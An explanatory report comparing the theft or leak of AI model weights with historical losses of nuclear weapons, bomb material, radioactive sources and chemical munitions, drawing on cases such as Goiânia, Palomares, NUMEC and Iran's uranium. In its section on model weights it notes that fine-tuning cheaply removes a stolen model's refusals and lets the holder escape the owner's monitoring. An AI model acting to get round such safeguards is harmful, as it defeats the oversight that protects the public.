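# Losing custody of AI systems compared with losing nuclear and chemical materials

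## What does it mean to lose custody of a weapon, a material or an AI model?

Loss of custody means that the rightful holder of a weapon, a material or an AI model no longer controls who can possess or use it. Over the past eighty years, armies, hospitals and factories have lost custody of nuclear weapons, bomb material, radioactive sources and chemical munitions. AI developers have a much shorter history of such losses, and people who study AI disagree about whether the earlier cases help in understanding losses of AI models.

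In September 1987 two scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a capsule of radioactive caesium from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic. Four people died of radiation injuries, and clean-up teams eventually recovered most of the caesium. In March 2023 someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan for LLaMA, a language model that the American company Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Within days anyone could get a copy, and nobody has recovered the copies.

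The nearest official term for what happened in Goiânia is "out of regulatory control", used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear material and advises states on guarding it. In a draft glossary, the IAEA (2020) applies the term to material present in a large enough quantity that an authority should control it, but where that control has failed or never existed. The term refers to direct control by an authorised person, so material can qualify even while some of the rules still apply to it. Similarly, the developer of a leaked model may keep the copyright and have a good case in court, but still have no control over who runs the file.

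### How custody fails

Radiation specialists use the term "orphan source" for a radioactive source that was abandoned, lost, misplaced, stolen or passed on without permission, or that no authority ever controlled (ICRPaedia, *Orphan source*, 2019). The table separates these very different events, adds others that matter for weapons and files, and gives a typical example of each.

| Kind of loss | Weapon or material | AI model |
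|---|---|---|
| Accident | A bomber crashes with its bombs aboard | An employee uploads a private model to a public page |
| Theft by outsiders | Thieves drive off with a van carrying a source | Hackers copy the model from a company's servers |
| Insider removal | A plant worker carries out uranium a little at a time | An engineer copies the model before changing jobs |
| Capture | An army overruns a depot | An army recovers a drone with a model on board |
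| Abandonment | A clinic closes and leaves its machine behind | A bankrupt firm sells its disks without wiping them |
| Unrecorded loss | The books and the scales disagree, and nobody knows why | Someone copied the file and no log shows it |
| Unauthorised use in place | An operator secretly makes plutonium in a declared reactor | An intruder with a stolen password runs the model on its owner's servers |

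A single case can fall under several rows. In Goiânia, for example, a radioactive source was abandoned and then stolen. Insiders also include people whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge. The IAEA calls them "unwitting insiders", and the term would fit an AI engineer who opens a malicious attachment.

Most nuclear losses do not involve anyone who wanted a weapon. States voluntarily report incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. These include theft and unauthorised possession, use, transfer and disposal, whether intentional or not. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) says the database held 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. The IAEA judged that 3,147 of the incidents had no connection,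 or probably none, with trafficking or malicious use. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359, nearly 8%, were connected, or probably connected, with either, and that the IAEA could not tell for the rest. Many thieves seem to have wanted the device for its scrap value. Someone who breaks into an AI company's servers and copies a model probably wants the model itself, so a low rate of harm in the nuclear record would not by itself predict a low rate for stolen models.

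Unrecorded loss is the hardest kind to think about, because the holder may never learn of it. Nuclear plants compare the material on their books with the material they can measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is seldom exactly zero, since powder sticks in pipes and instruments have errors, so a theft can be concealed within it. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists this among the known methods of concealment, and uses the term "protracted diversion" for taking small amounts until they add up to enough for a bomb. IAEA inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material is. This whole system of accounting and inspection is called nuclear safeguards. A developer cannot detect the theft of a model by taking stock in this way, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in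 place, so only a record of access could show the loss.

Unauthorised use can count as a loss of custody even when the thing being used stays in place. Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with such use, which the IAEA calls misuse. Its example is a state that puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, irradiates it and takes out plutonium, all without moving the reactor. An intruder who gets answers out of a model through someone else's account is doing something similar, except that the owner can stop it by closing the account.

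### Bomb material, radioactive sources and chemical agents

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and the IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched when that share is at least 20%. A radioactive source is sealed radioactive material used in medicine or industry, such as the Goiânia capsule. It can injure people and contaminate a neighbourhood, but it cannot explode. Its radioactivity falls by half over each half-life, the time it takes half of the radioactive substance to decay.

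The IAEA plans inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains why these figures are not the minimum needed for a bomb, though they are often read that way. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can hardly afford, so the number has become a political matter among its members. The IAEA uses an even lower threshold for guarding material than for inspecting it, and its strictest category begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium.

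A thief who stole nuclear material would still have to turn it into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that making finished bomb components takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and 3 to 12 months from uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235. Both estimates assume that the necessary plants already exist and that someone has tested the process, conditions that few thieves could meet.

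The chemical agents sulfur mustard, sarin and VX appear repeatedly in the record of lost munitions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans them, describes their effects in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* Sulfur mustard is an oily substance that blisters the skin, eyes and airways; it injures many people and kills a small share of them. Sarin and VX are nerve agents. They block an enzyme that the body needs to switch off nerve signals, which overstimulates muscles and glands and, at high doses, stops the heart and diaphragm from working. Sarin persists in the environment only briefly, while VX stays for long periods and can kill in a dose of a few milligrams.

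The treaty also defines abandonment more narrowly than everyday speech does. Abandoned chemical weapons are those that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without that state's consent. Shells that a government buried on its own land and forgot do not qualify, although they pose the same danger to anyone who digs them up.

### What leaves when a model leaves

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a developer's computers adjust billions of these weights until the model performs well, and the finished weights hold the model's abilities. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. A single run needs far less computing than training did, so the file is worth stealing because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can skip training, the most expensive step. The target is usually a frontier model, one about as capable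 as the best that exist at the time.

Most people who use such a model have only hosted access, meaning that they send requests to a model that stays on its owner's servers and never handle its weights. The owner can monitor their requests, refuse some of them and cut users off. Model safeguards, as distinct from nuclear safeguards, are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use. Someone else who obtains the weights escapes the owner's monitoring at once and can usually remove the refusals too. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a modest amount of further training, or fine-tuning, removes common guardrails easily and at little expense. Some developers accept this and publish their weights for anyone to download. Releasing these open-weight models is not a loss of custody, because the owner chose to do it, but it shows what the aftermath of a loss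 would look like.

Distillation falls between hosted access and theft. Someone sends a hosted model many questions and trains a second model on the answers, which copies part of the first model's ability without obtaining its weights. The owner keeps custody of the weights but loses some of what made them valuable. There is no good parallel with nuclear material. The closest may be a foreign engineer who learns enough from visits to a plant to build a worse one at home.

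### Decay, scarcity and detectability

One argument for treating stolen AI as a worse problem than stolen uranium is that a lost AI model can never be recovered. On this argument, recovering lost nuclear and chemical materials was workable because they decay, they are scarce and detectors can find them, and an AI model has none of these properties.

Lost nuclear material can be hard to recover, which weakens any contrast with AI that assumes recovery is reliable. Plutonium-239, the main plutonium isotope used in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million years, so neither will become harmless while anyone is looking for it. Highly enriched uranium also emits so little penetrating radiation that modest shielding can hide it. The IAEA counts roughly 400 thefts during transport, and in more than 59% of them the material is still missing.

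A perfect copy of an AI model's file will be as good in ten years as it is today, so decay would have to mean that the model becomes less useful to its holder, or less dangerous to everyone else, while the file stays the same. That could happen if the holder's hardware wears out, if defenders fix the software flaws that the model is good at finding, or if anyone can download a better model. In the last case, the stolen model might still do damage, but its marginal harm (the harm that the loss adds to what people could already do without it) would shrink towards zero.

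Fissile material is scarce because few plants can make it, and when police recover some of it, the thief has less. Nobody can make a copied model file scarce in this way, because recovering one copy doesn't remove the others. If scarcity helps at all, it must be scarcity of something else the holder needs, such as advanced chips, electricity, or people who know how to run a large model.

Monitors at borders and scrapyards can detect the radiation from many radioactive sources. A stolen model file emits no comparable signal, so detection would have to rely on indirect evidence from outgoing network traffic during the theft, the purchases and power use of whoever runs the model, or patterns in its outputs that reveal its origin.

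### Who compares AI with nuclear technology

The nuclear comparison is popular with people who build AI. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison and trace it to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have both cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an equivalent agency for AI. The US president and Department of Energy have called the country's AI effort "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to the Angry Planet podcast episode *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*.

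Policy writers who make this comparison usually focus on chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, recording where each one is and stopping smugglers. They also argue that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar case, using the example of a 960-megawatt data centre campus next to a nuclear power station, both of which are visible and can be monitored. This argument is persuasive for training a frontier model but less so for running a stolen one, since the thief needs only enough chips for inference and can keep them in an ordinary building.

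In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She sorted them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. None of these areas is specifically about losing and recovering material. The closest work is on nonproliferation, which is about keeping things from spreading and is less useful once they have spread.

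Hatz's central finding is that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once proposed international control of the atom. It also shows what will not transfer to AI. For example, scholars who examined the idea of an "IAEA for AI" mostly advised against copying the agency directly, and Hatz counts that conclusion as a lesson. Her sample leans towards scholars who find the comparison worthwhile, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case and works that make no recommendations for AI. The review is therefore better evidence of how the comparison can be useful than of how many experts accept it.

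Critics raise much the same differences across the works Hatz read. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead it, outsiders struggle to verify what anyone is doing with it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. It also has many uses, while a nuclear weapon has one. Two of the critics' arguments bear directly on loss of custody. Klyman and Piliero note that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across a border unnoticed, while very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. The contrast is real, but their nuclear example is a state building a programme, and a few kilograms of uranium in the boot of a car are much easier to miss. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, favour controls on chips but concede, Hatz reports, that chips are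 harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A published or stolen model could let people bypass the hardware controls altogether.

Horowitz and Kahn agree with other critics that AI lacks a scarce input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium, and they cite large-scale chip smuggling to China as evidence that even chips are hard to withhold. But they argue that a nuclear weapon matters because a state has one, however old and crude it is, while the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. If they are right, a stolen model from a few years ago might interest hardly anyone, whereas a stolen bomb from 1950 would still change a country's standing in the world.

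## What happened when nuclear weapons and bomb material went missing?

There is no confirmed theft of a complete nuclear weapon. Most of the missing weapons fell from aircraft or sank with ships, and most of the evidence about them is American. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* counts six unrecovered weapons. Both figures could be too low. *U.S. Department of Defense Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980* reprints the official summaries with commentary that calls them incomplete and vague, and notes that the Pentagon's reporting system leaves out some significant mishaps. Soviet submarines also sank with nuclear weapons aboard, and Moscow has published far less about them.

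### Four accidents with American bombers

| Accident | Weapons aboard | Search or clean-up | What stayed behind | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tybee Island, Georgia, 1958 | One bomb without its nuclear capsule | More than nine weeks | The whole bomb | None |
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 | Two hydrogen bombs | Digging to about 15 metres | Part of one bomb, containing uranium | 3 aircrew |
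| Palomares, Spain, 1966 | Four hydrogen bombs | 80 days to recover the bomb that fell in the sea | Plutonium in the soil | 7 aircrew |
| Thule, Greenland, 1968 | Four hydrogen bombs | About four months to remove ice and debris | Plutonium on the seabed and probably a uranium part | 1 airman |

The Tybee bomb is the only one of these eleven that the military never found at all. On 5 February 1958, a B-47 bomber on a simulated combat mission collided with a fighter. After three failed attempts to land, the crew dropped the bomb into shallow coastal water so that its 400 pounds of conventional explosive would not go off in a crash. An Air Force bomb disposal squadron and about 100 Navy personnel searched three square miles with hand-held sonar and drag cables and found nothing.

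The Air Force reconsidered the case in 2001, after a congressman asked it to. According to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons and Counterproliferation Agency's *Air Force Search & Recovery Assessment of the 1958 Savannah, GA B-47 Accident* (2001), the bomb probably lies nose-down under 5 to 15 feet of seabed. Side-scan sonar cannot find it there, and the bomb contains too little iron for a magnetometer to work well. Sonar that reaches below the seabed takes 12 days to cover one square mile, and the search area could be as large as 20 square miles. The Air Force chose to leave the bomb in place, partly because disturbing the old explosive would be more dangerous.

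Radiation measurements have not helped find the bomb either. In 2004 a group of private searchers reported raised radiation levels in the area. The military took its own measurements, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases findings of Wassaw Sound survey* attributes the radiation to natural mineral deposits. The bomb has been missing for almost seventy years, even though its owner, the date of its loss and its rough position are known.

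The bomb has also hurt nobody. A bomb of this type could produce a nuclear explosion only with a removable capsule of nuclear material inside, and the custody receipt from the day before the flight shows that this one had no capsule. A Pentagon official listed the weapon as complete in a 1966 letter to Congress, but the receipt is better evidence because the people who handed over the bomb wrote it at the time.

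The Goldsboro accident came much closer to disaster. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up in the air and released two hydrogen bombs. One descended by parachute and landed nearly undamaged. The other hit a waterlogged field at high speed and broke apart, and crews stopped digging without recovering a section that contained uranium. The Air Force then bought an easement, so nobody can dig there without permission.

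Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a training document for a military course, credits safety devices with preventing the bombs from arming at Goldsboro and Palomares. But the Goldsboro bomb with the parachute had gone through most of its arming steps as it fell. In a 1969 memo, later declassified, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion of several megatons. His account is compatible with Reese's, since a safety device did work, but he thought relying on one such switch was reckless.

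At Palomares and Thule, the conventional explosive in some of the bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Reese explains that this explosive surrounds the nuclear material and has to fire at many points at once to squeeze it evenly. A fire or an impact sets it off at one point, and the uneven blast destroys the bomb and scatters the plutonium.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over the Spanish coast. Two of the bomber's four nuclear bombs burst on the ground near Palomares, and a third landed more or less intact. A local fisherman saw the fourth fall into the sea. The US Navy's submersible Alvin found it in deep water in March, but a lifting line broke and the bomb slid away. The Navy raised it on 7 April. American troops shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States, but fences still surround contaminated land near the village.

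Two years later a B-52 with a fire in its cabin crashed on the sea ice near the American air base at Thule, and the explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. Crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. For decades journalists suspected that a whole bomb was still under the ice. The Danish researcher Svend Aage Christensen reviewed the declassified documents for the Danish government and concluded in 2009 that the Americans had been searching for a uranium rod from inside one of the bombs. In 1968 the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air, and Reese lists these two accidents among the reasons.

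All eleven people who died in the four accidents were aircrew. Longer-term harm is harder to count because plutonium is most dangerous as dust in the lungs, where it may take decades to cause a cancer that looks like any other. Since 2022, American law has presumed that certain cancers among veterans of the Palomares and Thule clean-ups came from that work, but this is a rule for awarding benefits and does not measure how many people fell ill.

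Recovery contributed less to this outcome than one might expect. The missing capsule, the surviving switch and the physics of a lopsided blast prevented nuclear explosions, and mud or deep water kept the remains away from anyone who might have wanted them. The owners also knew within hours that something was missing, which has rarely been the case when bomb material was stolen.

### Uranium and plutonium in the hands of smugglers

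Police and border guards have seized weapon-usable material about twenty times since the Soviet Union collapsed. The table lists the best-known cases.

| Seizure | Material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, Russia, 1992 | About 1.5 kg of uranium, 90% enriched | Police came across the thief while arresting his neighbours for another theft |
| St Petersburg, Russia, 1994 | About 3 kg of uranium, 90% enriched | Police arrested the would-be sellers |
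| Munich, Germany, 1994 | About 363 g of plutonium | Undercover agents had offered to buy it |
| Prague, Czech Republic, 1994 | About 2.7 kg of uranium, 87.7% enriched | An anonymous tip led police to a parked car |
| Georgian–Armenian border, 2003 | About 170 g of uranium, 89% enriched | Border guards stopped a smuggler |
| Tbilisi, Georgia, 2006 | About 80 g of uranium, 89% enriched | Undercover police posed as buyers |
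| Tbilisi, Georgia, 2010 | About 18 g of uranium, 89% enriched | Undercover police posed as buyers |
| Chisinau, Moldova, 2011 | About 4 g of uranium, roughly 72% enriched | Undercover police posed as buyers |

The uranium in the table totals about 7.5 kilograms, of which about 6.7 kilograms is uranium-235. That is a little over a quarter of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The Munich plutonium was less than a twentieth of the significant quantity for plutonium. By the IAEA's measure, none of these thieves had enough for a bomb, although a buyer who combined several such purchases would have come closer.

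These amounts are tiny compared with world stocks. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, from an international panel of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. An error of 0.1 per cent in the uranium figure would be more than a tonne, over a hundred times the total in the table.

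Almost none of the owners had reported a loss before the police found the material. The thief in the Podolsk case, Leonid Smirnov, was an engineer at a plant that made reactor fuel. Over several months in 1992, he took small amounts of uranium from the plant on more than twenty occasions and kept them at home. He had no buyer, and later said he had hoped to afford a new refrigerator and stove. Smirnov knew that the plant's bookkeeping allowed for a loss of about 3% in processing, so he kept his thefts within that margin.

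### How a theft hides in the accounts

The calculation that Smirnov defeated is simple:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480. According to its books, 120 should remain. If the measured stock is 117, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

Whether a 3-kilogram gap is alarming depends on how accurate the measurements are. If their combined error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, a plant with nothing missing would show a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. Inspectors could set an alarm at 3.3 kilograms, which would go off falsely about one year in twenty, but it would miss a 3-kilogram theft more than half the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more thefts but cause more false alarms. The problem grows with the size of the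 plant, because a 1% error at a factory that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The most famous such gap was at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) in Apollo, Pennsylvania, which turned highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. In 1965, the US Atomic Energy Commission added the plant's opening stock to its receipts, subtracted shipments and the uranium still there, and found a gap of about 178 kilograms since the company began work in 1957. The commission attributed about 84 kilograms to known causes, such as waste that the company had buried or discharged. That left about 94 kilograms unexplained, nearly four significant quantities. A later government tally put the total gap for the years up to 1968 at 269 kilograms.

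Some American officials, including senior people at the CIA, came to believe that the uranium had been stolen for Israel's weapons programme. NUMEC's founder, Zalman Shapiro, had close business ties with Israel, and Israeli intelligence officers visited the plant in 1968. Prosecutors never charged anyone, and Shapiro denied the theft until his death.

Evidence also supports the innocent explanation. NUMEC was a sloppy plant that did a great deal of scrap recovery, which is hard to measure. Losses continued after new owners took over, and federal investigators traced much of the later shortfall to uranium in workers' clothing, air scrubbers, floors and pipes. Large accidental losses are therefore plausible before 1965 too, though this doesn't show that all of them were accidental. The equation gives 94 kilograms whether the uranium is in the floor or in another country, so the suspicions rest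 entirely on other evidence about who visited the plant and what spies later learned.

### Iran's uranium

The largest current gap is in Iran. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, consistent with the statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) that Iran had more than ten significant quantities.

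Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it since the war began. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, agreed to new inspection procedures that September and cancelled them in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA's board voted in September to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China oppose it and can veto it.

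In November 2026 the IAEA told its member states that the lack of information was "a matter of proliferation concern" and that it could resume work at short notice. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports Iran's reply that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening further attacks. The agency also does not know the location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

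The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms on one day in June 2025. The agency has since lost continuity of knowledge, so it cannot say how much there is now, in what form or where. News reports often present the figure as current by saying that Iran "maintains" that amount.

Losing a record of this kind is different from losing the material. Iran is the rightful holder of the uranium under the treaty, and its officials may know where every container is. If so, the inspectors have lost track of the uranium, but Iran still has custody of it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges it likely that the stock survived the June strikes. Satellite pictures from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried. The uranium might be under rubble, in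 a new hiding place or partly destroyed. Someone might also have stolen some of it in the confusion, though there is no public evidence of that.

If inspectors regained access, they could fill in much of the record by finding the containers, weighing them, measuring the enrichment and comparing the total with the June 2025 figure. A full match would be reassuring, but a shortfall of 20 kilograms could be due to either bomb damage or diversion. The inspectors would then be in the same position as the investigators at Apollo. An AI company with a gap in its access logs could not make this comparison, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

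### What eighty years without a detonation prove

As far as anyone knows, no lost or stolen weapon or bomb material has ever produced a nuclear explosion. That count is unusually reliable because a nuclear explosion is hard to miss, but it is much harder to draw conclusions about risk from it.

Suppose such explosions occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in 80 years is then e^(−80*r*). That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3.7%, so the usual 95% upper bound on the rate is about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of an explosion within the next decade would be nearly one in three. Eighty years without an explosion are strong evidence against an average rate of one every ten years, but they are too few to tell whether the rate is one every thirty years or one every ten thousand.

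The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Little bomb material existed in 1946, and the guarding and accounting that had protected it in the Soviet Union weakened abruptly in the 1990s. If the danger from theft began in 1992, there are only about 35 quiet years to count, and the upper bound rises to nearly 9% a year.

A similar calculation applies to the 32 American accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each had carried the same independent chance of one, that record would be compatible with a chance as high as 9% per accident. In fact the chances were very unequal. The Tybee bomb had no chance of a nuclear explosion, so its failure to explode is not evidence about complete bombs. The physics of a lopsided blast is a good engineering reason to think the risk was usually far below 9%, though Jones's memo is a good reason to think it was not negligible at Goldsboro.

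Before stolen material can cause a nuclear explosion, somebody has to steal enough of it, avoid the police, find people who can build a weapon, give them time and equipment, and then decide to use the result. The absence of such explosions shows only that all these steps rarely succeed together. It does not show which step usually fails, so it cannot show that theft is rare. This limits how far the nuclear record applies to AI, because a stolen model is already built.

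Seizures do not fill this gap, because they show only the thefts that failed. If police catch a share *p* of all thieves, the number of thefts is the number of seizures divided by *p*. Twenty seizures would mean 25 thefts if police catch four in five thieves, and 200 if they catch one in ten, and we cannot tell from the seizures which is closer. The thieves in the table were also easier to catch than most. Several were amateurs who offered samples to strangers, some of whom were police. After the Munich case, critics accused German intelligence of creating the demand that brought the plutonium to Germany. A thief stealing to order for a government would not have needed to look for a buyer.

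A few cases hint that some material is still missing. Oleg Khintsagov, the seller in Tbilisi in 2006, told the undercover buyer that he had two or three kilograms more. Smugglers lie about their supplies, so this material may never have existed, but if it did, nobody has announced finding it. The uranium seized in Moldova in 2011 closely resembled samples that police had found in Bulgaria in 1999 and in Paris in 2001, which suggests that several smugglers were drawing on one stolen stock.

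## How much harm have lost radioactive sources done?

Radioactive sources cannot explode, but lost ones have killed more members of the public than missing nuclear weapons have. The UN Information Service's *Backgrounder on UNSCEAR Reports* (2011) gives the best available count, from the UN's scientific committee on radiation. Between 1960 and 2007, 34 reported accidents involving lost, stolen or abandoned sources killed 42 members of the public, a little under one a year worldwide, and hundreds more people needed medical care. The committee left out malicious acts and noted that some less serious accidents never reached the scientific literature.

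### Goiânia, 1987

The accident in Goiânia began when a private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises around the end of 1985. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the clinic took one treatment machine and left another, which contained caesium-137, amid a dispute over who owned the contents of the old building. The clinic did not tell Brazil's nuclear regulator about these changes, although its licence required it to. Demolition crews then knocked down most of the building, and vagrants apparently used the treatment rooms that remained.

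The source was 93 grams of caesium chloride, a salt that dissolves easily, sealed in steel capsules. Outside the machine's shielding, it would give a person a metre away about 4.6 grays an hour. The gray measures how much radiation energy the body absorbs, and a sudden dose of about 4 grays kills roughly half of the people who receive it and get no treatment.

Two men heard rumours of valuable equipment in the ruins. By 13 September 1987 they had removed the part of the machine that held the source and taken it home in a wheelbarrow. Both were soon vomiting. One saw a doctor, who blamed an allergic reaction to bad food. The other kept working on the device in his garden and eventually pushed a screwdriver through the capsule's thin window. He thought the powder inside might be gunpowder and tried to light it.

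On 18 September a scrap dealer bought the pieces, and that night he noticed the powder glowed blue. He took it into his house, where friends and relatives came to see it over the next three days. He and a friend gave away fragments the size of rice grains, and several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The dealer's brother took some home and put it on the table during a meal, where his six-year-old daughter handled it while eating.

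By 28 September hospitals had admitted eleven people with symptoms that doctors mistook for food poisoning or skin disease. The dealer's wife blamed the powder. She and an employee put the remains of the source in a bag, took it by bus to the public health department and left it on a doctor's desk. The next morning a visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter from a uranium-prospecting office. The reading went off the scale while he was still some distance from the bag, so he assumed the meter was broken and went back for another. He arrived just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the bag into a river.

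Four people died within four weeks of entering hospital: the dealer's wife, the six-year-old girl and two employees who had worked on the pieces to extract the lead. Another 28 people suffered radiation burns. The dealer's estimated dose of 7 grays was higher than that of anyone who died, but he survived, possibly because he was often out of the house and so absorbed the radiation in several smaller doses. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found caesium on or inside 249 of them. Nearly three-quarters of those checked had come forward out of fear.

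The bag held less than a tenth of the caesium. Response teams searched for the rest in soil, on roofs and inside houses. They used a helicopter, detectors mounted in cars, and interviews with patients about where they had been. The teams found seven main contaminated sites and dozens of minor ones. According to the IAEA, more than 700 workers took part in the response. They demolished seven houses and removed topsoil from large areas.

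Cleaning up those 93 grams of caesium chloride produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste, or more than 275 lorry loads. The IAEA attributes this volume to very strict clean-up limits, which the authorities chose under political and public pressure. The waste must stay isolated for 300 years, according to *Goiania's Legacy*, from the International Radiation Protection Association. That is ten half-lives of caesium-137, enough to reduce its radioactivity to about a thousandth of its original level.

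The IAEA estimates that investigators accounted for 44 of the original 50.9 terabecquerels of radioactivity, or about 86%. The missing 14% could be caesium that nobody found, an error in the estimate, or both. The accident also harmed people who had never been near the powder. Sales of the state's main products, including cattle, cereals and cotton goods, fell by a quarter afterwards.

### Five other lost sources

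| Accident | Isotope | Time to discovery | Known casualties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goiânia, Brazil, 1987 | Caesium-137 | About two weeks | 4 dead, 28 with burns | About 86% accounted for |
| Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, 1983–84 | Cobalt-60 | About two months | No early deaths, at least 4 people with high doses | Most of the steel returned, some left in buildings |
| Samut Prakarn, Thailand, 2000 | Cobalt-60 | More than three weeks | 3 dead, 7 injured | Source recovered from a scrapyard |
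| Lia, Georgia, 2001 | Strontium-90 | About three weeks | 1 dead, 2 injured | Both sources recovered from a forest |
| Mayapuri, India, 2010 | Cobalt-60 | About six weeks | 1 dead, 7 injured | Pieces recovered from scrap shops |
| Western Australia, 2023 | Caesium-137 | About two weeks | None | Capsule found beside a road |

The Juárez accident also began with an unused radiotherapy machine. A clinic bought it second-hand in 1977, apparently never got a licence to operate it, and left it in a warehouse. In late 1983 the clinic's electrician and others took the machine apart, and someone broke open the capsule, which contained about 6,000 pellets of cobalt-60. *Contaminated Rebar from Juarez*, by the American university consortium ORAU, reports that they sold the machine to a scrapyard for $10. Their truck then broke down in a residential street with pellets still in the back. Neighbours gathered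 around it for weeks, and the children of one of the men held a tea party inside the truck.

The scrapyard's magnet mixed other pellets into steel scrap, which foundries melted into reinforcing bars and table legs. Nobody noticed until 16 January 1984, when a lorry carrying some of the bars took a wrong turn and set off a radiation alarm at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. By then the steel was on sale in two countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Contaminated Mexican Steel Incident* describes how officials used customer lists to trace 33,000 table parts. About 2,500 of them, found across 40 states, were radioactive. Between 500 and 931 tons of radioactive bars had also entered the United States. Some were already inside concrete, and the commission judged that any left there posed an insignificant risk.

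Juárez had no early deaths, partly because metal pellets do not dissolve or stick to skin as caesium salt does. But people may have died later, and a count of early deaths would miss them. Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 1999) reports that 7 people received 3 to 7 sieverts, 73 received 0.25 to 3, and 700 received 0.005 to 0.25. For gamma rays, a sievert is about the same as a gray. A common rule of thumb in radiation protection is that each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. This implies about 2 extra deaths if everyone was at the bottom of their band and about 22 if everyone was at the top. The rule is meant for low doses, so these figures are only a rough guide.

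In Samut Prakarn, a company had moved disused radiotherapy machines to an unsecured car park. Scrap collectors took part of one, and a scrapyard worker cut it open. The IAEA gives doses for 52 emergency workers who helped recover the source. The highest was 32 millisieverts, less than a hundredth of the dose that kills about half of the people who receive it without treatment. Recovery can therefore be fairly safe for people who know what they are dealing with.

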